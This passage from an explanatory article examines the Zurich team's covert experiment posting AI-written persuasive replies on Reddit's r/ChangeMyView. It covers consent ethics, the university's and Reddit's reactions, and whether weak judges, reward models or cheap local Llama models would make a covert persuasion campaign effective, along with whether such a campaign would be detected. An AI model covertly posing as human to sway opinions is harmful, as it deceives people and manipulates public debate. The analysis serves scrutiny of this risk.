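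The need for secrecy could justify not telling the OPs in advance, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't tell the moderators. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst sets out the usual conditions for research without consent: the risk must be no greater than in daily life, there must be no other way to answer the question, and the knowledge must be valuable enough to justify the research. Afterwards, the researchers must inform the participants and let them withdraw their data. Hurst adds that research in a community needs permission from whoever is responsible for that community, here the moderators. She thinks that posing as a trauma therapist probably meant the study wasn't low-risk, though she admits she might not have foreseen this when reviewing the plan.

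The moderators also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, citing OpenAI's test as proof that researchers can study persuasion using downloaded posts. That test harmed nobody on the forum, but it couldn't show whether any OP would have changed their view. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinion change in people who had consented, which comes closer to what the Zurich team wanted to know, but their design can't reproduce a reader's belief that the other person is human.

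*Can AI Change Your View?* states that the university's ethics committee approved the study. The university told 404 Media that the committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the team to justify its approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules fully. This advice was not legally binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal and declined to try to stop publication. It later promised stricter reviews and consultation with online communities before such experiments. The researchers themselves decided not to publish.

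Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. One of the researchers wrote to a colleague that they were receiving dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic.

### Does a weak judge make misuse less likely?

The Zurich team warned that others could use the same methods to sway public opinion or interfere in elections. Inaccurate judges would do little to prevent this. If the estimates above are roughly right, the AI replies would have won deltas in about 15% or 16% of discussions without a judge. Someone who can't tell which replies will work can also post many of them, since each takes almost no effort to write.

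Such a campaign would benefit most from better selection if it used a small, cheap model. With the reward model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama moved opinions by about 9 points instead of 6, as much as or more than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Anyone can run a model of that size on their own hardware, without commercial developers' safeguards. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on data from tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants.

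Deltas would be a free but probably poor alternative. Classifiers trained on thousands of them choose the winning reply in about 65% of matched pairs. In the tournament example, that accuracy raises the success rate by less than three percentage points. Collecting new outcomes by posting is also slow. The Zurich accounts earned only 137 deltas in four months.

The 17% success rate on this forum also doesn't mean that a covert campaign could reverse the opinions of 17% of the public. The OPs had asked for counterarguments, and a delta can mark a small concession. Hackenburg and colleagues raise a similar doubt about their own results, because people outside a paid survey may not be willing to have long political conversations with an AI.

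Detection probably matters more than the quality of the judge. The Zurich team reports that no user voiced suspicion that AI had written the comments. But Lee wrote in a statement quoted by the Deccan Herald that Reddit had detected many of the fake accounts. He did not say how many, or whether Reddit had found them before the researchers came forward.
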